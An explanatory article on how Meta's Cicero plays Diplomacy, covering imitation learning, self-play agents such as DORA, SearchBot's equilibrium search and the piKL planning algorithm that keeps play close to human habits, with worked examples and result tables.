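# Cicero in Diplomacy: what imitating human players achieved and what planning added

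## The game of Diplomacy and the agent Meta built

Cicero is a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain with one another and then move armies and fleets across a map of Europe. Researchers at Meta built it and entered it in an online league from August to October 2022, without telling the human players that one opponent was a machine. Its average score was more than double theirs. Meta's researchers announced Cicero that November. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes it as the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the game.

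A program can learn a game by copying people who play it well, or it can search for moves that beat whatever people do. Cicero does both, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from copying people and how much from searching for better moves.

### Rules and scoring

Allan Calhamer designed Diplomacy in the 1950s. Its seven players play Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey in the years before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, including sea areas, and 34 of them are supply centres. Each centre sustains one unit, an army or a fleet, and a province can hold only one unit at a time. Russia starts with four centres and everyone else with three, which leaves 12 unowned. Once those are taken, a player can gain centres only by taking them from other players. Whoever controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright.

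Every game year, starting in 1901, has a spring turn and a fall turn, and each turn begins with negotiation. Players talk privately in twos and threes and may say anything to each other. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), even written agreements are not binding. Each player then secretly writes one order for every unit, and all seven players reveal their orders at once. A unit may hold, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet may also carry an army across water. The game uses no dice, so the position and the orders alone determine the result.

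Talking matters in Diplomacy because of support orders. All units have equal strength, so one unit alone cannot drive out another. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives an example in which France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy while a German army heads for the same province. With one army against one, neither gets in. If France also orders its army in Marseilles to support the move from Paris, it has two against one, and the army from Paris enters Burgundy. The army in Marseilles must stay where it is that turn to give this support. Italy can prevent the French advance by ordering an army from Piedmont into Marseilles. Even if this attack fails, it cuts the support, and France and Germany are back to a standoff.

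The supporting unit can belong to another player. An English army in Belgium also borders Burgundy and could give France the same support as the unit in Marseilles. But England writes its orders in secret, so France has to persuade England beforehand and learns whether it kept its word only when everyone's orders are revealed. With three or four units at the start and neighbours on several sides, a power seldom has enough strength to make progress alone. The game's design makes victory unlikely without help from other players, according to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), though only one player can reach 18 centres.

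Mostly nobody does. The remaining players agree to a draw, or the organisers stop the game at a fixed date, which for Cicero's games was the end of 1908. The points then need dividing. The rulebook gives every survivor of a draw an equal share, but Meta's researchers used the sum-of-squares score, in which a player's share is the square of that player's centres divided by the sum of everybody's squares. Suppose a game stops with the centres split like this:

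| Centres held | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 100 | 64 | 36 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Share of the score | 42.0% | 26.9% | 15.1% | 10.5% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 0% |

The squares add up to 238, so the leader scores 100/238, or 42%, with only 29% of the centres. The average score across the seven players in any game is one seventh, or 14.3%, which makes it the natural comparison for the percentages in research on Cicero. The player with five centres holds slightly more than a seventh of the map but scores below average. Squaring also strains alliances until the end of the game, because the leader can raise its score from 42% to almost 50% by taking one more centre from the player in second place. A solo winner gets 100% and the others get nothing.

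The version of the game described so far, with free private negotiation, is called full-press Diplomacy. In no-press Diplomacy, players only submit orders. They can still signal, because an unrequested order to support a neighbour's unit is a fairly clear offer of friendship, and *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) treats such orders as a form of communication. Much of the research that led to Cicero used the no-press game.

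### Some terms from machine learning and game theory

An *action* in Diplomacy is a player's whole set of orders for the turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports an average of 26 valid orders per unit and up to 17 units per player. At that average, a player with ten units has about 10¹⁴ possible actions, too many for any program to list.

A *policy* gives a probability for each action a player might take in a given situation. For example, France might attack Burgundy with probability 70% and hold with probability 30%. Randomizing is useful because everyone moves at once, so an opponent who can predict France's orders can prepare for them.

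*Imitation learning*, or behavioural cloning, produces a policy by training a model to predict what human players did in recorded games. Cicero's data came from 125,261 games played on webDiplomacy.net, 40,408 of which included the players' messages. This kind of training doesn't reward winning, so if people usually make a mistake in some position, a model that imitates them accurately will usually make it too.

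A *value function* is a model that estimates each player's expected final score from a board position. A program can compare its options by working out the board position each would produce this turn and estimating the scores from there, without playing every option through to the end of the game.

In *self-play*, an agent improves by playing copies of itself and shifting its policy towards actions that led to better results. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards. Self-play needs no records of human games, and it produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go.

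A *best response* is the action with the highest expected score, given a prediction of what the other players will do. Suppose attacking Burgundy leaves France with an expected final score of 20% if England supports the attack and 10% if it does not, while holding gives 15% either way. If France puts the chance of English support at 80%, attacking has an expected score of 18% and is the best response. If France puts the chance at 40%, attacking has an expected score of 14%, so France should hold.

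Players' policies form an *equilibrium* when each is a best response to all the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to play each sign a third of the time. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play methods will find an equilibrium policy, and if the game is balanced, that policy does not lose on average against any opponent.

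The guarantee does not hold with seven players who can help each other. There may be many equilibria, and strategies from different ones may not work well together. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who has learned only one is dangerous in a country that uses the other. A self-play agent can likewise settle on conventions that no human ally shares. Bakhtin and colleagues had seen this happen with a self-play method that was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in no-press games with several human players.

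The obvious remedy is to keep the agent's policy near human play, and for that one needs a measure of distance. *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a policy π and a human policy τ it is

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) ),

with the sum running over all actions a. For each action one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then averages these logarithms, weighting them by how often π plays each action. Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%. A policy with the same odds has a divergence of 0. A policy that splits evenly between A and B scores 0.51, and one that reverses the human odds scores 1.76.

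Always playing A, which drops the rarer human choice, gives a KL divergence of only 0.11. Always playing B gives 2.30, and this value grows without limit as B becomes rarer among people. Penalizing KL divergence therefore suits the purpose, because it lets an agent drop some human habits with little penalty but strongly discourages moves that people hardly ever play.

### Cicero in outline

Meta's *CICERO* (2022) describes the program's operation as a four-step loop. First, a model trained on human games uses the board and the conversations so far to predict what every player will probably do this turn. A planning algorithm called piKL then revises those predictions towards actions with a higher expected score, while keeping them close to what people would do, and Cicero chooses its own action in response to the revised predictions. The *intent* of the next message consists of this action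 and one for the player Cicero is about to address. If Cicero is Austria and plans to move from Vienna to Bohemia with the help of an Italian army in Tyrolia, the intent contains both orders, and a language model turns them into a friendly request for Italian support. The model writes several candidate messages, and filters remove those that make no sense, contradict the intent or would weaken Cicero's position. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and it submits the action from its latest plan when the talks end.

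Cicero's design combines imitation with planning. The language model learned to write from human messages. Imitation also produces the first forecast of everyone's orders and the human policy that the planner stays close to. Even the self-play that trained the value function penalised departures from human behaviour. Planning chooses among actions and, through the intents, also steers what Cicero talks about. Cicero's success might therefore come mainly from reproducing good human play or mainly from the planning that corrects it. Meta described an agent that relies on imitation alone as weak and easy to exploit, but measurement is needed to establish how weak it is and how much of the gap planning closes.

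### Why Diplomacy is a hard test of judgment

Diplomacy makes such measurements difficult, for much the same reasons that it is hard to play. A game that runs to the end of 1908 has 16 rounds of negotiation, and players are scored only after the last one. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. The single final score has to be used to judge every decision, from an opening move to a broken promise in 1904. Bakhtin and colleagues had only about 100,000 final results to learn from, and they called a game's outcome an "extremely noisy" guide to how good a mid-game position had been.

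The other six players also affect that number. A sound French attack on Burgundy may fail because England lied, and a rash one may succeed because Germany was busy elsewhere. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) cites an estimate of between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of all the players' actions in a single turn. Being open to cooperation is risky for artificial players as well as humans. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave artificial Diplomacy players a way to agree on joint plans. These players outperformed those that could not, but they were vulnerable to peers that made agreements and broke them. When players were ready to punish the offenders, cheating lost most of its advantage.

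The hardest part is working out what caused what. A support order often has no effect unless it exactly matches other units' orders, so an agent that learns by trial and error can issue the right order many times and see no benefit. The effects of messages are even harder to identify. If Austria sends Italy a friendly note and an Italian army supports Austria that turn, the note may have persuaded Italy. But Italy may have already decided to attack Germany and would have helped anyway, or the two players may have been getting on well for years and the note was one more sign of it. The game record looks the same in each case because it contains only what players said and did, not what would have happened if Austria had sent nothing. A model can correctly learn from thousands of such records that friendly messages tend to come before friendly moves without learning whether sending one would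 change anything.

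## How far imitation of human players goes

The 40,408 games with conversation in Cicero's training data contain 12,901,662 messages, about 320 per game. The website webDiplomacy removed the players' identities before it shared the data, and ran a program to delete personal details from the messages. Bakhtin and colleagues checked that program against 100 games that people had redacted by hand and found that it had missed nothing.

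The players differed a lot in skill and habits. Those in the top 5% by rating sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average player. The record contains every message the players sent each other and every order they gave, but it includes their reasons only when they told another player, and they may have been lying.

### Learning to write orders

An imitation model assigns a probability to each possible order on every turn of every recorded game, and training raises the probability of the order the player chose. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0.22 for a probability of 80%, 1.61 for 20%, and 4.61 for 1%. Over many examples, the model gets the lowest average penalty when its probability for each order matches how often people choose that order in such situations.

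An action can contain orders for a dozen units, so the model writes it one order at a time. If it has just ordered the French army in Paris to Burgundy, that order becomes part of the input for the next unit, and the model then assigns a high probability to the army in Marseilles supporting the attack.

Cicero's main model of human orders is a language model, so its input and output are both text. The input contains the conversations so far, earlier orders, the current position, the game's settings and the player's rating. In the output, "A BUD GAL" means that the army in Budapest moves to Galicia. Meta's researchers trained the model to write Diplomacy messages before they trained it to predict orders, so that it had already learned something about how players talk. It predicts the orders of all seven players, but always from one player's point of view. When Cicero plays England, the input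 includes England's messages with France and with Germany but not the messages between France and Germany.

A second imitation model, which the researchers used in self-play, takes only the board and recent orders as input. It still reflects some effects of the players' conversations, because it predicts everyone's orders jointly and players who have made a private deal tend to submit orders that fit together.

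The player's rating is in the input because most people on the site aren't experts. Bakhtin and colleagues computed Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, in which a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one. They divided the ratings into five groups of roughly equal size, labelled 1 to 5. During training, the label describes the player whose orders the model predicts, so the model can learn how group 5, roughly the top 20%, plays differently from the rest. The label is always 5 when Cicero itself plays.

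The label 5 selects a style of play, because nothing in the training marks 5 as better than 1. It makes the model more likely to choose what the top fifth of players would do in the same position, including their mistakes. The top fifth of players on a public website is a broad group, and a model that copied it perfectly would play like a typical member.

### DipNet

For years the best Diplomacy programs followed handwritten rules. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), the first program to rely on deep imitation learning was DipNet, which Paquette and colleagues presented in *No Press Diplomacy*. Most later no-press agents kept a similar architecture. DipNet learned from 156,468 human games, of which only 33,279 were no-press games. In another 105,266, players could talk privately, but the data left out their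 messages.

DipNet takes as input the board and the previous turn's orders, which help to reveal who is allied with whom. Its network passes information between neighbouring provinces 16 times, so a fleet near Norway can affect an order in Turkey. Eight times were enough, probably because no two places on the map are more than about eight steps apart. DipNet then writes orders from the top left of the map to the bottom right, so neighbouring units usually come close together in the sequence, and a mask removes illegal orders.

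Paquette and colleagues tested DipNet's predictions on games it had not seen in training. When they supplied the player's real orders for the earlier units, it predicted the next unit's order correctly 61.3% of the time. When it had to continue from its own predictions, accuracy fell to 47.5%, because one wrong prediction tends to lead to others. It predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time, compared with 4.2% for an untrained network with the same mask. Perfect accuracy is impossible because two good players in the same position will often choose different orders.

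The tests of DipNet's strength placed one copy of it in games with six copies of another program, then one copy of that program in games with six copies of DipNet. The opponents included GreedyBot, which takes neighbouring supply centres and cannot support an attack, and Dumbbot, which scores provinces by a formula and follows rules to coordinate its units. They also included Albert, the strongest program of the time, which estimates each order's chance of success and builds trust with other players without exchanging messages.

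| Opponent | Games won by one DipNet against six opponents | Games won by one opponent against six DipNets |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 100% | 0% |
| GreedyBot | 97.8% | 0% |
| Dumbbot | 74.8% | 0% |
| Albert | 28.9% | 5.8% |

DipNet, which had only learned to predict human orders, beat Albert, the best hand-written program. Seven equally strong players could each expect to win at most one game in seven. DipNet won about twice that share against Albert, and luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap, even over only 208 games. In a separate tournament with mixed line-ups, DipNet earned a rating of 28.1 on TrueSkill, a system for games with many players, and Albert earned 24.5.

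DipNet also learned something about cooperation. Paquette and colleagues counted how often a player's support for another player's unit was decisive, meaning that the attack or defence would otherwise have failed. This was true of 7.7% of such orders in human no-press games and 23.6% in games with private messages, which suggests how much talking helps players cooperate. DipNet reached 10.2% in games against copies of itself. A second version, trained further through self-play, was about as strong overall, with a TrueSkill rating of 27.4, but it lost some of the cooperation learned from people. Only 5.3% of its support for other players was decisive.

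But Albert was a weak opponent. In 2021, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* put DipNet into a pool of eight no-press agents and filled every seat at random from the pool. DipNet's average score was 3.7%, compared with 14.3% for an average agent. A newer imitation policy with a better network scored 7.9%, little more than half the average. The agents that searched for better moves took most of the points.

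### When a copy outplays the people it copies

Whether a model that matches human move frequencies can play better than people do depends on how the program turns the model's probabilities into a move. Suppose 60% of players find the right move in some position and the rest split evenly among four mistakes. An accurate model gives the right move 60% and each mistake 10%. If the program picks its move at random with those probabilities, it goes wrong as often as the players do, but if it always picks the most probable move, it never goes wrong in this position.

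Programs adjust this with a number called the *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, they use the model's probabilities unchanged. At lower temperatures, they usually raise each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. In the example, the right move's probability rises from 60% to 90% at a temperature of 0.5, and to nearly 100% when the temperature is close to zero.

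Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a model at temperature 1 cannot achieve a better average result than the best player it learned from. A model at a low temperature can, because choosing the most common move works like a majority vote among the players, in which individual errors cancel out. The main simplifying assumptions in their analysis are that all the players face the same positions and contribute equally to the data.

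They tested this by training small language models on chess games from the website Lichess. Each model learned from the written moves alone, without seeing the board or being told the rules. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Zhang and colleagues then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at around 1500, about 500 and 200 points above the best players in their data. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. That fits the way weak players lose at chess. They can play sensibly for many moves and then lose through a single blunder, and a majority vote will usually avoid a blunder that only a few of them would make.

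The third model did not surpass the players it imitated. Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of variety in the data. Always choosing the most common move filters out mistakes only when players make different ones. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a model that chooses this way falls into it every time. The small size of the models, which had to play without seeing the board, may also have limited the third one.

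Stronger evidence of a ceiling comes from Maia, a family of chess programs that learn purely by imitation. Each version learned from roughly 10 million Lichess games between players within a narrow range of ratings. The weakest versions, at low temperatures, seem to outplay the people they copy. But as *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* points out, when the players being copied get stronger, the programs improve much less than the players do. Maia1900, which copies players rated 1900 to 1999, ends up hundreds of rating points below them. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them.

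Maia1900 predicts its target players' exact move 53.2% of the time, slightly better than Maia1100's 51.1% for much weaker players. A program can therefore predict moves well and still play much worse than the people it predicts. Most moves in a chess game are fairly routine, and strong players often find the few decisive ones by working through the consequences.

The exception among Maia1900's results, that it keeps up with its players in bullet chess, supports this explanation. Each side in bullet has very little time for the whole game, so people cannot calculate much and have to rely on intuition, which is the part of their play that imitation copies best. This comparison uses Maia's public Lichess ratings, not a controlled experiment, but results in Go are similar. Programs that learned from the games of masters and top experts have not risen above a middling expert level on Go servers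 when they play by imitation alone. Adding search makes such programs much stronger and, with the right settings, also better at predicting human moves.

In Diplomacy, setting the rating to 5 therefore has a limited effect, because the best players are the hardest to copy at full strength. Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem either. In the pool of eight no-press agents, DipNet played at a temperature of 0.1 and the newer imitation policy at 0.5, and both still scored far below average.

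### An agreement that never existed

The discussion so far covers only moves on a board. Messages give an imitation model another way to fail, because an opponent can write them to mislead it. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which their model predicts England's orders. England has made its opening moves and has an army that a fleet can carry across the sea. The model assigns about 94% probability to a convoy to Norway, the natural continuation of England's opening.

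Russia would much prefer England's army to go to Belgium rather than Norway, because Norway borders the Russian home centre of St Petersburg, while Belgium is on the far side of Germany. So Russia writes to England, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England has not agreed to this. No units have moved since the first prediction, but the same model now predicts a convoy to Belgium with 85% probability.

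If the model were only predicting another player's orders, this would just be a bad forecast. But an agent that plays by imitation also uses the model to choose its own orders. If it were playing England, it would now probably send its army to Belgium simply because Russia claimed that England had already agreed to do so.

Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the model reverses cause and effect. Human players rarely thank each other for agreements that do not exist. The agreement comes first and leads to both the thanks and the convoy, so thanks for agreeing to a convoy to Belgium are an excellent predictor of that convoy.

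To illustrate the mistake with invented numbers, suppose England agrees to this convoy in 5% of similar positions, and Russia sends its thanks after half of those agreements but in only 0.1% of the cases without one. Then about 96% of these messages follow a real agreement, and someone looking through old games could rightly treat one as strong evidence of an agreement. But the 96% depends on Russia being honest nearly all the time. If Russia sends false thanks whenever it wants England's army out of the way, the message is no longer good evidence, but a model whose responses were fixed by the old games will still treat it as such.

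A human playing England would know whether they had agreed to anything, and even if they had, they could still consider whether Belgium was the better choice. The imitation model's input includes England's whole conversation with Russia, which contained no agreement, but one confidently worded message outweighed that. The model also never compares England's expected score after a convoy to Norway with its expected score after a convoy to Belgium.

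The researchers chose this one position to make a point, and they do not report how often the trick works. They present the causal explanation as a hypothesis, but it fits a broader pattern in their simulated games. Imitation agents there treated large numbers of friendly messages as a sign of a friendly relationship, so other programs could exploit them by writing a lot. Bakhtin and colleagues call pure imitation "brittle" because of such accidental links between talk and action.

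More data of the same kind would probably not help. Another 100,000 games between people who seldom give false thanks would contain the same link and make the model more confident in it. A rating of 5 would help only if strong players in the data had often received such messages and ignored them. A planner can instead estimate what England would gain or lose by going to Belgium before acting on the message. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero's planning removes this weakness.

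## Planning that stays close to human play

An agent that learns only from self-play avoids the human mistakes that an imitation agent copies, but it never learns what people expect from an ally.

### Self-play without human games

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* describes DORA, an agent that Meta's researchers trained without any human games. On each turn of a training game, DORA took a short list of actions for every player, estimated the scores that different combinations would lead to, and computed an approximate equilibrium. It then adjusted its value function towards the scores at that equilibrium. A second network, which proposed the actions for the list, learned from the equilibrium policies.

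Random sampling rarely finds good actions. In one position the researchers show, exactly two Austrian actions would dislodge a well-placed French unit, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million attempts. DORA therefore started from actions that already looked good, changed the orders of a few neighbouring units, and kept a variation if it scored better against the other players' current policies.

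This worked very well in France vs. Austria, a two-player variant on the usual map. Top players of the variant could practise freely against DORA before the games that counted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% in 13 games as France, the harder side. After a statistical correction for luck, its average score was 78%. Its policy was only an approximate equilibrium, though, and a program trained solely to find its weaknesses beat it about 90% of the time.

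Self-play's guarantee no longer holds with seven players, and the results changed completely. The researchers placed one agent among six copies of another, so an agent as strong as its opponents would score 14.3%. One of the opponents, SearchBot, is an earlier agent that uses human data to help it plan.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
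| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, run 1 | DORA, run 2 | 7.5% |
| DORA, run 2 | DORA, run 1 | 3.2% |

SearchBot did badly among six copies of DORA, so DORA was not simply weak. The two training runs are even better evidence, because they used the same method with different random numbers, yet each agent did poorly among copies of the other.

This is probably because they had learned different conventions. Suppose France has an army in Paris, England has one in Belgium, and both want to drive a German army out of Burgundy. France can attack with English support, or England can attack with French support. Either plan works if both players follow it. But if both attack, neither has the support to get in, and if both order support, neither attacks.

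Starting from human play helps, but further training can still make an agent play less like humans. The researchers also trained an agent whose networks were first trained on human games. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots, but only 3.2% among six DORAs. The best results came from stopping the training early and using the original human policy to propose actions throughout. Even so, when *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* compared the agents with human no-press games, this agent predicted only 37.8% of unit orders correctly, and DORA predicted 29.1%.

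The 2021 experiments had no human players in the seven-player game. A retrained DORA later played 50 no-press games, each with six people, and had an average score of 13%. Three expert players reviewed some of these games for *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* without knowing which agent they were judging. They criticised DORA for fighting too many neighbours at once, and one said it did not seem to allow for people wanting revenge.

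### One step of search over an imitation model

A program can also learn from human games and add planning. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) did this with SearchBot, described in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. They trained an imitation policy, called the blueprint, on the orders of players with above-average ratings in 46,148 webDiplomacy games. SearchBot lists each player's most probable actions under the blueprint, usually five per unit. To evaluate a combination of actions, it uses the blueprint to play the next two or three turns for every player and then applies a value function.

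SearchBot chooses among the listed actions by *regret matching*. In the earlier example, attacking Burgundy is worth 20% to France with English support and 10% without, and holding is worth 15%. France starts by giving each option a probability of 50%. If the program then draws support as England's action, this mix earns France 17.5%, so attacking has a regret of +2.5 points and holding has −2.5. Each option's next probability is proportional to its total positive regret, so France now always attacks. If England refuses support in the next round, holding would have earned 5 points more than attacking. Both options then have a total regret of 2.5, and France returns to 50% each. The program does this for all seven players at once, over hundreds or thousands of rounds.

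This search covers only the current turn, but it greatly improved play. One SearchBot playing against six copies of its blueprint scored 52.7%, while one blueprint playing against six SearchBots scored 0.9%. SearchBot also played 116 games on webDiplomacy against people who didn't know it was a program. It averaged 26.6% and ranked 17th of the site's 901 no-press players. Most of these games divided draws equally, and under sum-of-squares scoring it would have averaged 30.9%.

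Gray and colleagues also invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses. One expert at a time played against six copies of the same program, for 35 games per program. The experts averaged 39.1% against the older imitation agent DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. Better imitation had made the program harder to beat, and search pushed the experts' score below 14.3%, an even share among seven players. With each of the seven powers, they played SearchBot last, after practising against the other two programs.

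SearchBot's forecasts of other players are less convincing, because it in effect plans as if everyone else were also computing an equilibrium. The blueprint selects the candidate actions, but regret matching then doesn't account for how often people choose them. An action that people play 1% of the time can end up with a higher probability than one they play 60% of the time.

The opposite assumption is that everyone else plays exactly like the blueprint. Gray and colleagues tested this with an agent that played a best response to the blueprint. Among six blueprints it scored 69.3%, compared with SearchBot's 52.7%. Among six SearchBots, which did not make the errors it relied on, it scored 11.1%. People probably fall somewhere in between, since they have habits but also notice many of their worst mistakes before making them.

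### How piKL trades score against human habits

The planning algorithm piKL puts both considerations into a single quantity. If a player's policy is π and the anchor policy is τ, piKL maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ),

where u(π) is the player's expected score against the other players' policies and D is the KL divergence. The anchor policy comes from imitation learning, and the anchor strength λ sets the price of departing from it.

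Assume for the moment that the other players' policies are fixed, so each action a has a fixed expected score Q(a). The best policy is then

π(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another. At the best policy, this cannot increase U. That requires the quantity Q(a) − λ · ln(π(a)/τ(a)) to be the same for every action, and solving for π(a) gives the formula.

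Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, but A leads to an expected final score of 0.10 and B to 0.16. The policy depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (pure imitation) | 90% | 10% | 0.106 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 88% | 12% | 0.107 | 0.002 |
| 0.03 | 55% | 45% | 0.127 | 0.41 |
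| 0.001 | almost 0% | almost 100% | 0.160 | 2.30 |

People play A nine times as often as B, so B needs an advantage of λ · ln 9 to become equally likely. At λ = 0.03 this is 0.066, slightly more than B's actual advantage of 0.06, so B stays just below 50%. At λ = 0.001 an advantage of 0.0022 is enough. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores, so a value that suits one game may be far too high or too low for another.

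In a real game, the other players' policies are not fixed. If France becomes more likely to attack Burgundy, Germany has more reason to defend it, and that changes the value of the French attack. So piKL runs the calculation for all seven players over many rounds. In round t, it takes the average score that each action would have earned against the actions it drew for the other players in earlier rounds. With this average as Q(a), the player's next policy is proportional to

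exp[ (Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ) ].

The program then draws an action for each player from these policies and updates the averages. In early rounds, the number κ keeps the probabilities more even, so that a few unusual draws do not have too much influence. As κ shrinks towards zero over the rounds, the expression approaches the earlier formula. The final policy is the average over all rounds. When λ is zero, there is no anchor and the method is a standard algorithm called Hedge.

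The result this process converges to depends on the game. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* proves that the average policies approach an equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty included. At that equilibrium, changing policy can raise a player's original score, without the penalty, by at most λ · ln(1/p), where p is the lowest probability the anchor gives any action. If p is 10% and λ is 0.03, the limit is about 0.07.

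The guarantees for seven players are weaker. After enough rounds, no player could have done noticeably better on average by using any single policy throughout, with the KL penalty counted. The KL divergence from the anchor is also at most the range of possible scores divided by λ. With scores between 0 and 1 and λ at 0.1, this limit is 10, but even always playing B in the example gives a divergence of only 2.30. The theorem therefore does not ensure that piKL plays much like people at useful settings.

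The same formula appears in language model training. Developers often fine-tune a model to maximise a reward, commonly an estimate of how people would rate its answers, minus a constant times the KL divergence from the model they started with. The ideal model would give each answer its original probability times exp(reward/constant), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A language model has too many possible answers to compute this directly, so training adjusts the model's weights and only approximates it. piKL, by contrast, works with a short list of actions and repeats the calculation every turn.

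A more important difference is that in fine-tuning, the reward for an answer usually does not depend on what six other players are doing. Diplomacy needs the players' policies to fit together, and the formula gives only one player's best reply. In piKL, the anchor also helps predict what the other players will do. In fine-tuning, it mainly stops the model from drifting into odd answers that the reward estimate overrates. Earlier game-playing programs such as AlphaStar, which reached expert level in StarCraft II, used a similar penalty mainly to help them explore during training.

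### Stronger play and better predictions

Search can make a program stronger without making it less human, as shown in tests of Maia1900, a chess program that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999. The researchers combined Maia with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of moves that look promising under the imitation policy and a value function. This search approximately maximises expected score with a KL penalty, although it measures the divergence in the opposite direction from piKL. A setting called c_puct controls how closely the search follows the imitation policy.

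| Maia1900 | Human moves predicted | Score against Maia1900 without search |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 53.2% | 50% |
| c_puct = 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| c_puct = 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% |
| c_puct = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% |
| c_puct = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% |
| c_puct = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% |

With the anchor setting at 2, search makes Maia much stronger and better at predicting people's moves. Accuracy rises by only 1.1 percentage points, but the standard error is about 0.1, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Weakening the anchor further keeps making Maia stronger but makes its predictions worse.

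Search improves predictions most where people have more opportunity to calculate. For players rated around 1100, the gain was 0.2 points. For the 1900 group, it was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and an extra 15 seconds per move, although the 2.2-point figure is less certain. This fits the earlier evidence from bullet chess. Search also raised the accuracy of a model of professional Go games from 57.8% to 58.5%, and the program with search won 87.6% of games against the one without. None of these programs played against people in the experiments, so the results do not establish that Maia with search plays like a real 1900-rated player.

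For no-press Diplomacy, the researchers used piKL with up to 30 candidate actions per player. They compared its predictions with 226 human games and tested its strength against the imitation policy that served as its anchor:

| Planner | One planner among six imitation agents | One imitation agent among six planners |
|---|---|---|
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
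| piKL, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| piKL, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| Hedge, no anchor | 46.5% | 1.5% |
| Regret matching, no anchor | 46.2% | 1.4% |

With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored almost one and a half times the 14.3% that an agent as strong as its opponents would get. With λ at 0.001, which is a small penalty for unusual play, it scored higher than search without an anchor and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. Better forecasts probably help the planner because its opponents in this test choose their actions by imitation rather than by computing equilibria.

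Unlike in chess, adding search did not clearly improve on the predictions of imitation alone. piKL's advantage in strength over other planners nearly disappeared against more varied opponents. In the pool of eight no-press agents where pure imitation scored 7.9%, piKL at λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% and regret matching with the same networks averaged 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be chance. Planning accounts for most of the improvement over imitation in this pool, and the anchor makes the planner's play more human with no apparent loss of strength.

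The researchers found a similar pattern in Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score of up to 25. Two copies of an imitation agent averaged 8.8 points when they sampled their actions from its policy. Two copies with piKL at λ = 10 averaged 15.2 and predicted human moves at least as well. Search without an anchor exceeded 20 points but predicted only 25% of human moves, compared with 64% for imitation. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) extended the method and tested it in two large experiments with human Hanabi partners, where it outperformed an agent trained as an ordinary best response to imitation. The method's main limitation was that it needed a large amount of human data, which was available for Diplomacy but is not for many other settings.

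### Allowing for different kinds of players

Using a single λ assumes that all players are equally willing to depart from habit. But opponents vary, and the same person may play one turn carefully and rush the next. DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL) therefore draws a new λ for every player in each round of the calculation. A high λ represents someone who mostly follows habit, and a low λ represents someone who reliably finds the better action.

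This matters most for blunders. If people make a mistake 10% of the time and it lowers their expected final score by 0.15, piKL with λ fixed at 0.03 gives it a probability below 0.1%. If λ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.001, the probability rises to about 3%, because players with the higher λ still make the mistake fairly often. The planner can then prepare for a blunder without relying on it.

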